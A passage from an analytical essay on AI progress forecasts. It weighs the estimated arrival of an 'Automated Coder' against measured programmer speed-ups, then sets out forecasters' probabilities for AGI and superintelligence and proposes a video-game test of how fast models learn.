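Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these assumptions, the Automated Coder would arrive about 21 months after mid-2026 ($5 \times \log_2 19$). Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that models can complete, gave similar dates. A comparison with *AI 2027* also gave a similar date, and it suggests that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

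The agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance, because the same people chose the numbers for all of them. The present speed-up from AI is especially uncertain. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought the true figure was higher because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was 4 times. The calculated wait is 33 months with a starting speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting speed-up of 4.

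An Automated Coder would also not be AGI, which the project defines as an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and expects to come later. All the project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The calculation has no separate term for generation speed or recurrence, though one member of the project allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in order. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would make the gap between the Automated Coder and AGI at least six months, so these forecasters seem to expect serial delays of months rather than decades.

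Others expect even faster progress. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Erdil is more sceptical, but he still gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil also expects that in 2027 models will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. How quickly they learn each game would help to test premise 5. If they need weeks of practice on each one, the gap in data efficiency will remain. If they learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, as people do, models will have achieved fast learning on roughly the chips that companies are installing now.
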